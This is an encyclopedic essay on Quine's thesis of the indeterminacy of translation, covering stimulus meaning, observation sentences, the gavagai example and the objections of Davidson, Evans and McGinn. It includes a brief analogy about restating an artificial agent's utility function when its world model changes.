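# Indeterminacy of radical translation and the choice of the simpler translation manual

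## Radical translation and the thesis that rival manuals can both be right

The indeterminacy of translation is a thesis in the philosophy of language about what, if anything, makes a translation correct. W. V. Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that two schemes for translating the same foreign language could each fit everything its speakers say and do, or would say and do in other circumstances, and still give translations that contradict each other. He added that neither scheme would then be the one correct scheme, because nothing in the world favours it over its rival. Raatikainen (2005) observes in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* that most philosophers find this hard to accept. They disagree, however, about what is wrong with the argument and even about what exactly the thesis is.

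Quine wanted mainly to challenge a view of meaning that many philosophers took for granted, rather than to study how linguists work. On this view, a sentence expresses a meaning (a "proposition"), and a second sentence translates the first if it expresses the same one. If nothing makes one translation correct and its rival incorrect, there is no shared proposition for translators to find.

### The linguist's task

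Radical translation is Quine's term for translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met, without an interpreter. The linguist must work from the forces that act on the speakers' senses and from their observable behaviour. Translators nearly always have more help than this. Frisian and English have many related words, and Hungarian and English, which do not, have traditional equivalences that developed along with a shared culture. Quine admitted that nobody does radical translation in its pure form, since in practice one can find a chain of people who each know a neighbour's language.

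A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation of the whole sentence. Listening for more remarks is a poor way to test this guess. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that translate as "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one sentence at a time, so the linguist hears each on different occasions and cannot tell that a person who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask speakers "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether they agree, disagree or do neither.

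The linguist needs to know the speakers' words for yes and no to interpret their answers. Suppose they keep answering either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat a speaker's remarks and see which word the speaker usually gives in response; that word probably means yes. Another test is to answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn. The word that upsets the speaker less is the better candidate for yes. Either test could mislead, and if all the later translation goes badly, the linguist may have to swap the two words.

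The linguist learns speech dispositions this way. These are what a speaker would say, or would agree or disagree with, in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Quine thought of them as like the fragility of a glass, which is there even if nobody drops the glass, because its structure would make it break if dropped. Likewise, a speaker's readiness to agree to "Gavagai" at the sight of a rabbit is a physical state of the speaker, presumably of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* contrasts this with the question of whether Caesar, if he were in charge, would use the atom bomb or catapults, a conditional that Quine thought had no such state behind it.

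Unlike "Gavagai", most sentences cannot be matched with English sentences by watching what prompts speakers to agree to them. Nothing in view would prompt a speaker to agree to a sentence about the origin of the world, for example. The linguist therefore cuts utterances into recurring parts, guesses that one part corresponds to an English word and another to the plural ending, and uses the parts to translate new sentences. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. They go beyond what behaviour can check, but the linguist needs them because a language has infinitely many sentences and there is time to study only a few. The result is a translation manual, a systematic scheme that assigns to every sentence of one language a sentence of another. Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, treat a manual as a mathematical function that takes a foreign sentence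 and returns a set of equivalent home sentences. Two manuals then differ if their outputs differ for even one foreign sentence.

### The thesis itself

Quine came to the thesis through a cruder version, in which two people would respond alike to every possible stimulation yet mean quite different things by many of the sentences they share. One can object that a difference in meaning that could never show up is no difference at all. Quine thought the objection deserved an answer, so he restated the point in terms of translation manuals, which anyone can compare side by side. The manuals can be "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another."

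This is possible, on his account, because adjustments elsewhere in a manual can offset a strange translation in one place, keeping the overall pattern of connections among sentences, and between sentences and stimulations, the same. Sentences with firm links to stimulation leave little room for such differences. Any acceptable manual will translate "Gavagai", as a whole sentence, as something about a rabbit. The serious conflicts arise over sentences less closely tied to stimulation, such as those of theory or religion.

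Later in the same chapter, Quine made clear that he meant translations so different that anyone who follows one manual must reject what the other prescribes. The two translations could even differ in truth value, provided that no stimulation would encourage anyone to assent to either. He distinguished this from two weaker claims. One is that linguists can divide a language into words and parts of speech in different ways and still translate whole sentences the same way. The other is the platitude that a sentence has several acceptable paraphrases.

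Quine had no example of rival manuals. Known languages come with one established way of translating them, and building a rival would mean redoing the whole job from nothing. He argued instead that observation can settle only a few sentences, and the hypotheses resting on them have to cover all the rest. This makes rival manuals plausible but does not prove that any exist, and in late work he called the thesis a conjecture. (By contrast, he thought it almost trivial to prove that there are rival manuals that differ only over which objects single words refer to.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for caution. A good manual has to preserve both the links between sentences and stimulations and the links among sentences that make a person who accepts one more likely to accept another. It is far from obvious that two conflicting manuals could do both.

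### Three claims that are easy to run together

Martin and Smith find three claims in Quine's writings. The first is that all possible evidence, handled by the best scientific methods, supports more than one manual equally well. The second is that a sentence translates another only according to some manual, much as one town lies to the left of another only for a traveller facing a certain way. The third and boldest is that no relation of translation exists in the world, so there is nothing for a manual to be right or wrong about.

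Philosophers usually call the claim about evidence "underdetermination" and keep "indeterminacy" for the bold claim. But Martin and Smith use "indeterminacy" for the claim about evidence, which can confuse anyone reading several papers.

The claim that there is no single correct manual does not follow from the claim that no possible evidence could identify one. Perhaps one manual is correct, but human beings are made in such a way that they can never find out which. Martin and Smith think Quine relied on an inference to the best explanation. On their reading, he reasoned that if no possible evidence could single out a correct manual, the likeliest reason is that there isn't one. This is a respectable kind of argument, but it is not a proof, and it might rule out too much. Quine believed that theories in physics also go beyond all possible evidence, yet he did not conclude that there are no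 atoms. He thought translation was worse off than physics, and much of the later dispute is about whether he had good grounds for that.

The thesis depends on what "fact of the matter" means. Suppose two accounts contradict each other but fit the same possible evidence. There is a fact of the matter between them if something in the world makes one true and the other false. If nothing does, the choice between them is indeterminate. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* adds that only the choice between accounts can lack a fact of the matter, not a single sentence taken alone. Suppose a foreign word denotes rabbits. That is a fact about the word, since it would have denoted something else if its speakers had used it only for rain. But on Quine's view, there is no fact about whether it denotes rabbits rather than whatever it denotes on a rival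 account that fits just as well. The rival may differ in its ontology, the kinds of things that exist according to a theory. One manual might interpret the speakers as talking about rabbits, and another as talking about brief stages in the lives of rabbits.

For Quine, a translation manual is right if it fits the speakers' dispositions, and it cannot be right in any further sense. A manual that translates "Gavagai" as "Horse" is wrong because those dispositions rule it out, but two rival manuals that both fit them are both right. Quine can therefore say without contradiction that both manuals are right and that there is nothing to be right about, since the second claim denies only that any further fact makes one manual right and the other wrong.

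Quine never denied that translation is possible or useful. Raatikainen quotes a late remark in which Quine calls translation important and often right, and sums up the thesis as the claim that "right translations can sharply diverge". More than one manual might meet his practical standard of success, which was that conversation runs smoothly, each side can often predict how the other will react, and what the foreigners report is coherent and believable.

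### What Quine has to assume

The story of the linguist does not by itself show that rival manuals can both be right. When the linguist runs out of evidence, one might conclude merely that some facts are beyond a linguist's reach. Quine rejected that conclusion on the basis of three general views.

Naturalism is the view that philosophy has no standpoint above science from which to judge it. Quine wrote that we find out what is real "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy". He used "science" broadly, to include psychology, economics and history as well as physics, and regarded it as common sense pursued with more care. He also appealed to science to justify naturalism, and accepted the circularity. For translation, naturalism implies that sentences have meanings over and above their use only if our best account of the world needs such meanings. A speaker's strong inner sense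 of meaning something definite does not settle the question. A critic can accept all this and still defend meanings, because linguistics and psychology are sciences too and may turn out to need them. Martin and Smith take roughly this approach when they recommend that linguists look for behavioural evidence that favours one set of mental structures over others.

Quine's physicalism holds that every real difference involves a physical difference. Nothing happens, not even "the flicker of a thought", without some microphysical rearrangement. He did not think all good science could be restated in the vocabulary of physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates the view with temperature. Once you know the average kinetic energy of a thing's molecules, you know all there is to know about how hot it is. Likewise, if no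 physical difference makes one translation manual true and its rival false, there is no fact of the matter between them. Quine applied the same test to some everyday talk of belief. There may be nothing in a person's nerves that determines whether the person really believes in the essential nobility of man or only pays lip service to it.

It is less clear how much of the argument rests on physicalism. Raatikainen points out that Quine later called it irrelevant, and said one could hold the "rankest mentalistic ontology" and still face the indeterminacy. If so, physicalism is not needed as a premise for the claim that manuals conflict, though it explains what Quine meant by a fact. Physicalism also leaves open which physical facts bear on meaning. Brains are physical, and a bilingual's brain presumably embodies some particular way of pairing the sentences of the two languages. Quine granted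 this, but answered that a second bilingual could have a conflicting pairing and still use each language exactly as the first does. This answer succeeds only if differences between brains that never show in the use of either language are not differences in meaning, and physicalism alone does not establish that.

Quine's argument here depends on his behaviourism about language, the view that linguistic meaning goes no further than what people can gather from observable behaviour in observable circumstances. His reason was how people learn to talk. Children are not born knowing a language and cannot read minds, so they learn by watching others speak, trying it themselves and being corrected by adults. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine wrote that psychologists may choose whether to be behaviourists, but "in linguistics one has no choice". The view is less harsh than it sounds, since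 Quine assumed plenty of innate machinery for learning and let the translator use blushing, stammering, running away, customs and rites as evidence, as well as answers of yes and no.

Raatikainen thinks the argument depends on this premise and fails because of it. Even if speakers learn only from public behaviour, so that what they know about meaning cannot go beyond such behaviour, meaning itself might, because it might depend on what their surroundings actually contain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid that people call "water" is a different substance with the same look and feel. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same speech dispositions, but Raatikainen argues that it would be a mistake to translate one planet's word by the other's. If so, dispositions do not determine every fact about translation. Raatikainen concedes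 that this leaves less room for indeterminacy but does not rule it out. That seems right, because Putnam's case depends on two different liquids in two different places, whereas a rabbit and a stage in its life always occur together.

### Restating a machine's goal

A similar difficulty can arise for an artificial agent, even when no foreign language is involved. An agent's world model represents the states the world can be in and how they change. Its utility function assigns a number to each state in that model, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The function has no number for a state that the model does not contain. An agent that learns may replace its model with a better one, perhaps with a different ontology, and someone or something then has to restate the goal in terms of the new model.

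A machine built to keep a tank of water hot might at first model the tank as having a single property, warmth, which is low, medium or high. Its utility function *U* gives these the values 0, 1 and 2. Later the machine adopts a model in which the tank contains moving molecules and there is no property of warmth. To continue its job it needs a bridge, which is a mapping from the states or terms of one world model to those of another. If the bridge *b* maps each new state *t* to an old state, the restated utility of *t* is *U*(*b*(*t*)).

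The bridge *b* could pair warmth with either the average kinetic energy of the molecules or their total kinetic energy. If the thresholds are chosen to match, the two bridges always give the same answer while the tank is full. They can disagree once half the water is drained, because half a tank of nearly boiling water has a higher average but a lower total than a full tank of lukewarm water. The old model didn't represent the amount of water, so nothing in it favours either bridge.

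An engineer would probably pick the average, because people who own hot-water tanks care about temperature. But that is a fact about the owners, not about the machine's original goal. One might instead pick the simpler bridge. Quine let linguists use working maxims of that general kind as long as nobody mistook them for laws of speech behaviour, and by the same reasoning simplicity would make a bridge convenient without making it correct. The comparison may not fully hold, since engineers can open up a machine and ask its designers about it, and Quine's linguist had no such options. But if it does hold, a machine that settles on total energy, and so prefers the full lukewarm tank, is not mistaken about its old goal.

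## What behaviour does settle: stimulus meaning and observation sentences

Quine thought that speakers' behaviour settles how to translate some of their sentences and leaves the rest open, which is why there can be rival translation manuals. If behaviour settled no translations, almost any manual would pass, and the indeterminacy thesis would be hard to take seriously. Quine therefore tried to define, in terms of behaviour alone, the part of a sentence's meaning that a linguist can discover by experiment.

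### From verdicts to stimulus meaning

After identifying the words for yes and no, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and records each situation and the answer. Some of the answers have nothing to do with the situation.

On the day of a giraffe hunt, a speaker will say yes to a sentence meaning roughly that somebody is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in view when the linguist asks. Quine therefore counted towards a sentence's stimulus meaning only the stimulations that prompt, or bring about, a yes or no. To test for this, the linguist asks a question and gets a no, lets the speaker see a rabbit, then asks the same question again and gets a yes. The sight of the rabbit prompted the yes. Dolan (1967) distinguishes what prompts the answer from what elicits it, which is the sight of the rabbit together with the question.

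Quine insisted that stimulations, not rabbits, prompt a speaker's answers. A speaker will say yes to a good fake seen from the right angle, just as to a real rabbit, and may not answer at all if a real rabbit is in bad light. He took a visual stimulation to be the pattern of light reaching the eye over a short period, with a blindfold before and after, and he meant to include the other senses too. A single instant would be too short, because some sentences report movement and because a speaker might not say yes to a rabbit shape that appeared only for a moment in a scene with no other sign of a rabbit.

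The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the set of all stimulations that would prompt that speaker to assent. More exactly, a stimulation *s* belongs to the set if there is some stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent if asked just after *s′*, and would assent if then given *s* and asked again. The negative stimulus meaning has the same definition with assent and dissent swapped. The stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of these two sets. Most of the stimulations in them will never occur, so the linguist can only sample and generalise.

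Here is a small invented example. One column gives a villager's answers to "Gavagai?" and the other gives the linguist's own answers to "Rabbit?".

| Stimulation | "Gavagai?" (villager) | "Rabbit?" (linguist) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: a rabbit in plain view | yes | yes |
| *b*: a lifelike toy rabbit | yes | yes |
| *c*: a dog in plain view | no | no |
| *d*: a movement in the grass | neither | neither |
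| *e*: the same movement, with a long-winged fly above it | yes | neither |

Suppose further trials show that the stimulations did prompt these answers. Among these five, the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the villager is {*a*, *b*, *e*} and the negative is {*c*}. For "Rabbit", the linguist's sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. Stimulation *d* belongs to none of these sets. The definition therefore needs both an affirmative and a negative set, since knowing everything that gets a yes would not tell you what gets a no.

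### The rabbit-fly

The two sentences differ over *e*. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits and that people can recognise from a distance by its long wings and erratic flight. The villagers know about the fly, but the linguist does not. We would naturally say that "Gavagai" just means "Rabbit", and that the villagers happen to know more about flies.

Quine thought no experiment could support that division. The linguist can filter out private information, such as one speaker's memory of seeing a rabbit on that spot a minute ago, by asking other people on other days. This doesn't work for the fly, because everybody in the village knows about it. One could just as well say that the look of the fly has become part of what "Gavagai" means. If the linguist showed the villagers a fly over bare rock, they would presumably say no, but this only adds a row to the table, and nothing in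 the table marks some rows as meaning and others as information. Quine thought even a complete history of how the villagers came to use the word would not help, because the meaning could have changed as the information spread.

Other mismatches are less deep. A villager may say no even when a rabbit's ears are in plain sight, because he assumes the linguist wants to know whether there is anything to shoot.

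The linguist looks for stimulus meanings that nearly match and attributes the remaining differences to interference. Quine admitted that in practice the linguist would settle on "Rabbit" after a couple of trials, confident that any people in rabbit country will have some short expression for rabbits. So even the easiest translation relies on an assumption about people.

### Observation sentences

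"Gavagai" is an occasion sentence, which a speaker assents to or dissents from only when something present prompts a fresh verdict. With a standing sentence, the speaker can repeat an old verdict later without new prompting. The difference is one of degree, since "The Times has come" needs new prompting once a day and "The crocuses are out" about once a year. The longer a verdict lasts without renewal, the fewer stimulations would change it, and the less we can learn about the sentence from its stimulus meaning. We can learn very little this way about a sentence of theoretical physics.

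An occasion sentence can still be hard to translate. The sight of a man's face may prompt you to agree to "Bachelor", but only because of what you already know about him. Two people with different acquaintances will have very different stimulus meanings for the sentence. So a linguist cannot pair the Spanish "Soltero" with "Bachelor" by comparing what prompts a Spaniard to agree with what prompts an English speaker to agree.

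For any one English speaker, though, "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" have the same stimulus meaning. A visiting Martian could discover this by asking the speaker "Bachelor?" and "Unmarried man?" about many people, without learning which of them were bachelors. Such a match does not establish that two sentences have the same meaning. Quine described an explorer who calls one peak "Everest" when seen from Tibet and another "Gaurisanker" when seen from Nepal, then finds that they are the same mountain. The two sentences then have the same stimulus meaning for the explorer because of a discovery about geography, not about the meanings of words.

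An observation sentence is an occasion sentence whose stimulus meaning hardly varies from speaker to speaker. This too is a matter of degree, with "Red" near the top, "Rabbit" somewhat lower because of such things as fakes, and "Bachelor" at the bottom. Quine accepted stimulus meaning as a reasonable notion of meaning only for sentences near the top. He also pointed out a weakness in his definition. Because the definition measures agreement, information that everyone shares, like the villagers' knowledge of the fly, does not count against a sentence.

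### Not, and, or

The linguist can also use verdicts to identify some logical words, whatever the sentences are about. An expression is negation if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. It is conjunction ("and") if people assent to the compound exactly when they would assent to each part. It is alternation ("or") if people dissent from the compound exactly when they would dissent from each part. The sentences have to be short because people lose track of long ones.

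These tests rule out a tribe that openly accepts contradictions. To assent to "*p* and not *p*", a speaker would have to assent to both *p* and "not *p*". But if a speaker who assents to *p* doesn't dissent from "not *p*", the linguist has misidentified the word for "not". As Quine recognised, this follows from the tests rather than from a discovery about how people think.

The tests also have a gap, because the verdicts on the parts of a compound do not always fix the verdict on the whole. If someone hides a coin under one hand, you would say no to "It is heads up and it is tails up", though you have no verdict on either half. You also have no verdict on either half of "It is heads up and it dates from an even year", but here you have none on the whole. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, conceded that a speaker may reject a conjunction without rejecting either part, and that "or" has a similar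 gap. He still thought that behaviour does much more to settle the translation of these words than that of "all" and "some", which depends on which objects the speakers are talking about.

### Four results, and what they rest on

In *Word and Object*, Quine drew up a list of what the linguist can do before making any guesses about words:

1. Translate observation sentences, with the ordinary risk of error in generalising from samples.
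2. Translate "not", "and", "or" and other connectives of that kind.
3. Recognise the sentences that a speaker would accept after any stimulation whatever, which Quine called stimulus-analytic, and those that a speaker would always reject.
4. Find out whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, even without knowing how to translate either.

The third item establishes only that people are sure of a sentence, not what it means. Both "2 + 2 = 4" and "There have been black dogs" are stimulus-analytic for nearly everyone. A linguist who settles in the village and becomes bilingual can do better on sentences like "Bachelor", by noticing which English sentence the same sights now prompt. Translating everything else depends on analytical hypotheses.

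All four results assume that the linguist has identified yes and no correctly. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka objected that a tribe might have no standard way of expressing assent and dissent. Quine agreed, and gave the Germans, the French and the Japanese as examples. A French speaker says "oui" to agree with a positive question but "si" to contradict a negative one. Quine also made the larger concession that the decision about what to count as assent is itself a working hypothesis, "on a par with the analytical hypotheses", and comes first only because the definition of stimulus meaning needs it.

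Suppose the linguist has the words for yes and no the wrong way round. "Gavagai" then appears to have the stimulus meaning of "No rabbit here". The word for "not" still passes the test for "not", since it still reverses every verdict. The word for "and" now passes the test for "or", because speakers seem to reject the compound exactly when they reject both parts. The whole scheme is consistent, so no amount of further questioning would expose the mistake. People's unprompted remarks of "Gavagai" when rabbits appear do expose it, but they count as evidence only if people mostly volunteer what they believe. Relying on this assumption probably makes little practical difference to Quine's account, because a mistake this large would show up everywhere else in the villagers' lives. Still, it means that stimulus meanings are not raw data, since the linguist has already done some interpreting to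 get them.

### Whose stimulations?

A harder problem is what counts as the same stimulation for two people. The linguist is supposed to find that "Gavagai" has roughly the same stimulus meaning for the villager as "Rabbit" has for the linguist, which requires that both can receive the same stimulation. Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, follows Quine's struggle with this requirement over three decades. *Word and Object* described stimulations as patterns of light at the eye, but Quine later explained that he had meant the firing of sensory nerve endings. Two people share no nerve endings, and one person's nerve endings don't correspond one to one with another's.

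In 1960 Quine called the translation of "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" a genuine hypothesis, because the stimulus meanings of the two sentences are either roughly alike or significantly different, whatever the linguist guesses. He said that analytical hypotheses have no such objective matter to be right or wrong about. This contrast depends on comparing stimulus meanings across people, and if that comparison makes no sense, the contrast is doubtful.

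In a 1965 lecture, Quine remarked that it surely ought not to matter whether different people's nerve endings are alike. In 1981 he tried to define observation sentences one person at a time. A sentence would be observational for you if you always gave the same verdict on it when the same set of your receptors fired, and observational for a community if it was observational for every member. Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that a sentence could pass this test even if no member's verdicts agreed with anyone else's. For example, one villager might say yes to "Gavagai?" only when shown a rabbit, and another only when shown a hen.

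In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine gave up the appeal to likeness of stimulation between people, writing that "we can simply do without it". The villager has a stimulus meaning for "Gavagai" and the linguist has one for "Rabbit". The two are connected because conversation goes well when the linguist uses "Gavagai" where "Rabbit" would have been natural. Quine redefined an observation sentence as one on which speakers agree outright when they witness the occasion. In a passage that *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a set of course readings, reproduces, he said that rival manuals will still agree most firmly on observation sentences, but acknowledged that "their distinctive factuality is blurred now". Only the fluency of conversation and the success of negotiation remained "utterly factual".

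This leaves the indeterminacy thesis intact, which needs only that smooth conversation be possible under more than one manual. But it weakens Quine's favourite way of explaining the thesis, which was to contrast a translation backed by a fact with one that isn't. After 1990, translating "Gavagai" as "Horse" is a mistake because conversation with the villagers would go badly, and a separate mismatch of stimulus meanings no longer explains why.

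### Davidson's rabbit

Donald Davidson, who had criticised drafts of *Word and Object*, thought Quine should have tied meaning to the rabbit. Bergström sets out the dispute in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*. Davidson called Quine's theory proximal because it ties meaning to the nerve endings, the nearest link in the causal chain that leads to a belief. He preferred a distal theory, which ties meaning to something further out that speaker and interpreter can both observe. On this view, two sentences share a meaning when the same events, objects or situations cause, or would cause, people to assent to them and dissent from them.

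One of Davidson's arguments is that a proximal theory allows radical scepticism. Suppose that people could share patterns of stimulation, and that deer produce in some speaker the pattern that rabbits produce in the linguist. On a proximal theory, the linguist should translate the speaker's sentence as "Rabbit", which makes the speaker wrong every time a deer goes by. By that theory's standard, the linguist would have interpreted the speaker correctly and yet found almost nothing but error. On a distal theory, the translation is "Deer", and the error disappears. Davidson's other argument is against the obvious repair of counting different patterns in different people as equivalent. He said the only way to decide which patterns to pair up is to look at their causes outside the body, which makes the repaired view a "distal theory in transparent disguise".

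The argument from scepticism is the weaker of the two because it assumes that people share patterns of stimulation, and Quine had come to think they do not. Greimann (2005) also rejects this argument but claims in *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning* that the proximal theory fails for a closely related reason. If a speaker's stimulations completely determined meaning, the truth of "Snow is white" would depend entirely on the speaker and not on snow.

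Quine replied that some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no object for the two people to share. He didn't want to say that they share a situation, because he found situations vague and too much like the facts and propositions he wanted to avoid. Most importantly, he thought Davidson had assumed that people with different nerves can talk about the same rabbit, when this was what needed explaining. Quine eventually explained it by saying that people's similarity standards match. He kept stimulation at the nerve endings because he wanted to know how science gets from sensory input to a theory of the world. But he agreed that observation sentences are about things out in the world, and said that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's.

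By this point the two were partly answering different questions. Davidson was asking what fixes the content of a sentence, and Quine was asking what evidence people have for their theories. For Davidson's question, the external object seems the better place to start, but Bergström shows that it brings its own difficulties. Yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, yet "It's raining" means the same on both days. The distal theory must therefore appeal to kinds of event and explain what makes two events the same kind. It also has trouble with mistakes. If you say "It's raining" because someone is watering the lawn outside your window, a garden hose has caused your assent, but your sentence is still about rain.

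Bergström proposes that two people mean the same by an observation sentence if they tend to assent to it and dissent from it on the same occasions. This criterion refers to neither nerve endings nor external objects such as rabbits, and it resembles Quine's late view. Bergström suspects that there is no fact of the matter where the proximal and distal theories differ on whether someone has changed a word's meaning or merely acquired false beliefs.

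Kemp returns to the patterns of light that Quine used in 1960. Kemp proposes recording what reaches the surface of the body, such as light, sound, heat and chemicals in the air, and ignoring which nerves respond. Each entry lists a sentence, a place on the body, whatever is present there and the verdict. One entry might be "Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide, yes. An entry counts for the whole community if it holds for, say, 95% of the people tested. Kemp calls the result a stimulus field. Touch causes some trouble because bodies differ in size and shape, and the treatment of vision is simplified.

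The idea does seem to restore what Quine gave up, since two people can receive the same light even though they have different eyes. It also distinguishes the deer from the rabbit, because the two animals reflect different patterns of light. But it does not solve the problem of the rabbit-fly, because the villager and the linguist could receive exactly the same light and still answer differently, since only the villager knows that the fly is a sign of rabbits.

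## From sentences to words: gavagai and compensating adjustments

A linguist who has matched "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" has matched two whole sentences. Quine thought this evidence did not support the further conclusion that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. You can translate "for the sake of" into another language without finding any word there for "sake". Likewise, "Gavagai" may be a good way to report a rabbit in a language that has no equivalent of the noun "rabbit".

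### Where the words come from

To translate untested sentences, the linguist still needs analytical hypotheses, which are guesses that pair village words and constructions with English ones. The linguist usually forms a hypothesis when part of an already translated sentence seems to play the same role as an English word in the translation. Hypotheses need not pair words one to one, since a manual can translate a word differently in different contexts.

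The hypotheses have to fit what the linguist has already established about observation sentences and about words such as "not" and "and". Ideally, they should also translate sentences that the villagers would accept after any stimulation into sentences that English speakers would accept after any stimulation. Quine allowed exceptions here. For example, the linguist might translate a sentence that the whole village firmly believes as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", which English speakers don't believe. The linguist may keep this translation if avoiding it would make the manual much more complicated.

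All these requirements concern sentences that the linguist can check independently, so two sets of hypotheses could meet them equally well and still disagree about other sentences. Quine thought the guesswork would remain even if the linguist became bilingual. A bilingual linguist who writes a manual is in effect both linguist and informant, and may find the hypotheses so obvious that they don't feel like hypotheses.

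### Rabbits, stages, parts and rabbithood

Quine listed several things that "gavagai" might refer to besides rabbits. A rabbit stage is a brief segment of a rabbit's life. An undetached rabbit part is a part still attached to the rabbit, such as an ear. Rabbithood is the property that all rabbits share, and there is an instance of it wherever there is a rabbit. The rabbit fusion is a single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world.

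Whenever you see a rabbit, you also see a rabbit stage, some undetached rabbit parts, an instance of rabbithood and a portion of the rabbit fusion. The stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree that one of these is present would also prompt the speaker to agree that the others are. "Gavagai" therefore has the same stimulus meaning whichever of them the word refers to. Pointing doesn't settle the reference either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at all the others.

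The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts. But to ask this, the linguist must know which village expression means "is the same as". One can discover which stimulations people treat as similar, and can even do this with animals, but that doesn't reveal how people talk about identity, since two different rabbits can look exactly alike. The translation of "same" is therefore another analytical hypothesis, and the linguist can adjust it to suit the translation of "gavagai".

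### Two manuals and one set of answers

Here are parts of two manuals for an invented village language.

| Village expression | Whole-rabbit manual | Rabbit-stage manual |
|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| ipa | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| mek | two | from two animals |
| sorul | has lived for years | belongs to an animal that has lived for years |

The linguist now asks the villagers four questions.

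| Situation | Question and answer | Whole-rabbit manual | Rabbit-stage manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit runs behind a bush and comes out. The linguist points before and after. | "Gavagai ipa gavagai?" Yes. | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? Yes. | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage? Yes. |
| Two rabbits sit side by side. The linguist points to each. | "Gavagai ipa gavagai?" No. | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? No. | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage? No. |
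| One rabbit sits in the grass for a minute. | "Mek gavagai?" No. | Are there two rabbits? No. | Are there rabbit stages from two animals? No. |
| An old rabbit hops past. | "Gavagai sorul?" Yes. | Has this rabbit lived for years? Yes. | Does this rabbit stage belong to an animal that has lived for years? Yes. |

The villagers' answers are correct under both manuals. They would be wrong about the rabbit and the bush only if the linguist translated "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" but still translated "ipa" as "is the same as", because the stage before the bush and the stage after it are different. So a linguist who has already translated "ipa" as "is the same as" will conclude that gavagais are rabbits, while one who has translated it as "is a stage of the same animal as" will conclude from the same answers that they are rabbit stages.

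Similar adjustments work for the other candidates. If gavagais are undetached parts, "ipa" can mean "is part of the same animal as", so "yes" is the right answer about the ear and the foot. If "gavagai" names rabbithood, the villagers' "no" about the two rabbits is a problem, since both rabbits have the same rabbithood. The linguist can solve it by taking a question with "ipa" to be about whether rabbithood appears in the same animal both times.

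In each row of the table, the two English questions have the same correct answer. The example therefore supports the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that nothing settles which objects a speaker's words refer to. The indeterminacy thesis requires two translations of a whole sentence that contradict each other, which the example does not provide.

### Why success in use is not evidence

Suppose the linguist uses the whole-rabbit manual for years, and its translations of stories and theories never cause trouble. Quine denied that this would be evidence for the translations that nobody can check, because for them "mishap is impossible". New fieldwork only supplies more checkable cases, on which the rival manuals agree. The linguist can judge the rest only by the analytical hypotheses that produced them.

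McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, replies that we can dismiss the odd translations without any behavioural test. A person's word "rabbit" could switch from moment to moment between meaning rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, without changing when the person assents to it. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, because we reasonably assume that things stay the same unless we have evidence that they have changed. McGinn thinks we can also assume that meanings stay the same from one person to another, since the villagers are human beings with needs and senses like ours. Similarly, we don't suppose that some atoms have their electrical charges undetectably reversed.

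This would be good advice if there were a fact about what the villagers refer to and the linguist had to guess it. Quine agreed that linguists do guess this way. Someone who concludes that a gavagai is a whole rabbit, he wrote, takes for granted that the villagers are like us in having a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. But he denied that there is a further fact that would make this assumption correct. The comparison with atoms helps McGinn only if there are facts about reference, as there are about charge, and Quine disputed that there are facts about reference.

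### Evans and Fodor on combining words

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the odd translations break down when speakers combine words. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) sets out Evans's objections and tests how well a defender of Quine can answer them.

Suppose the villagers have a word, "blap", that seems to mean "white". They agree to "Blap gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If gavagais are undetached rabbit parts, "blap" can't be true of everything white, because the white foot would then be both blap and a gavagai, and the villagers should have agreed when they saw the brown rabbit. If "blap" is true only of the parts of white rabbits, it wrongly excludes white houses. Making it true of the parts of any white thing fixes this, but the foot is itself a white thing, so its parts would be both blap and gavagais, and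 the villagers should again have agreed.

Jerry Fodor, following Evans, considered a language with one word for rabbits and another for ears. On the parts translation, "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts and "ear" is true of undetached ear parts, so both words are true of any undetached part of a rabbit's ear. "That is a rabbit and an ear" should therefore be true when someone points to part of the ear, and "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should also be true. Ordinary speakers would reject both sentences.

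A defender of Quine can reply that the linguist should make more adjustments. Williams asks whether anyone can do this systematically, instead of inventing a new adjustment for each sentence, and works out detailed interpretations of part of English on which "rabbit" refers to stages or very small parts of rabbits.

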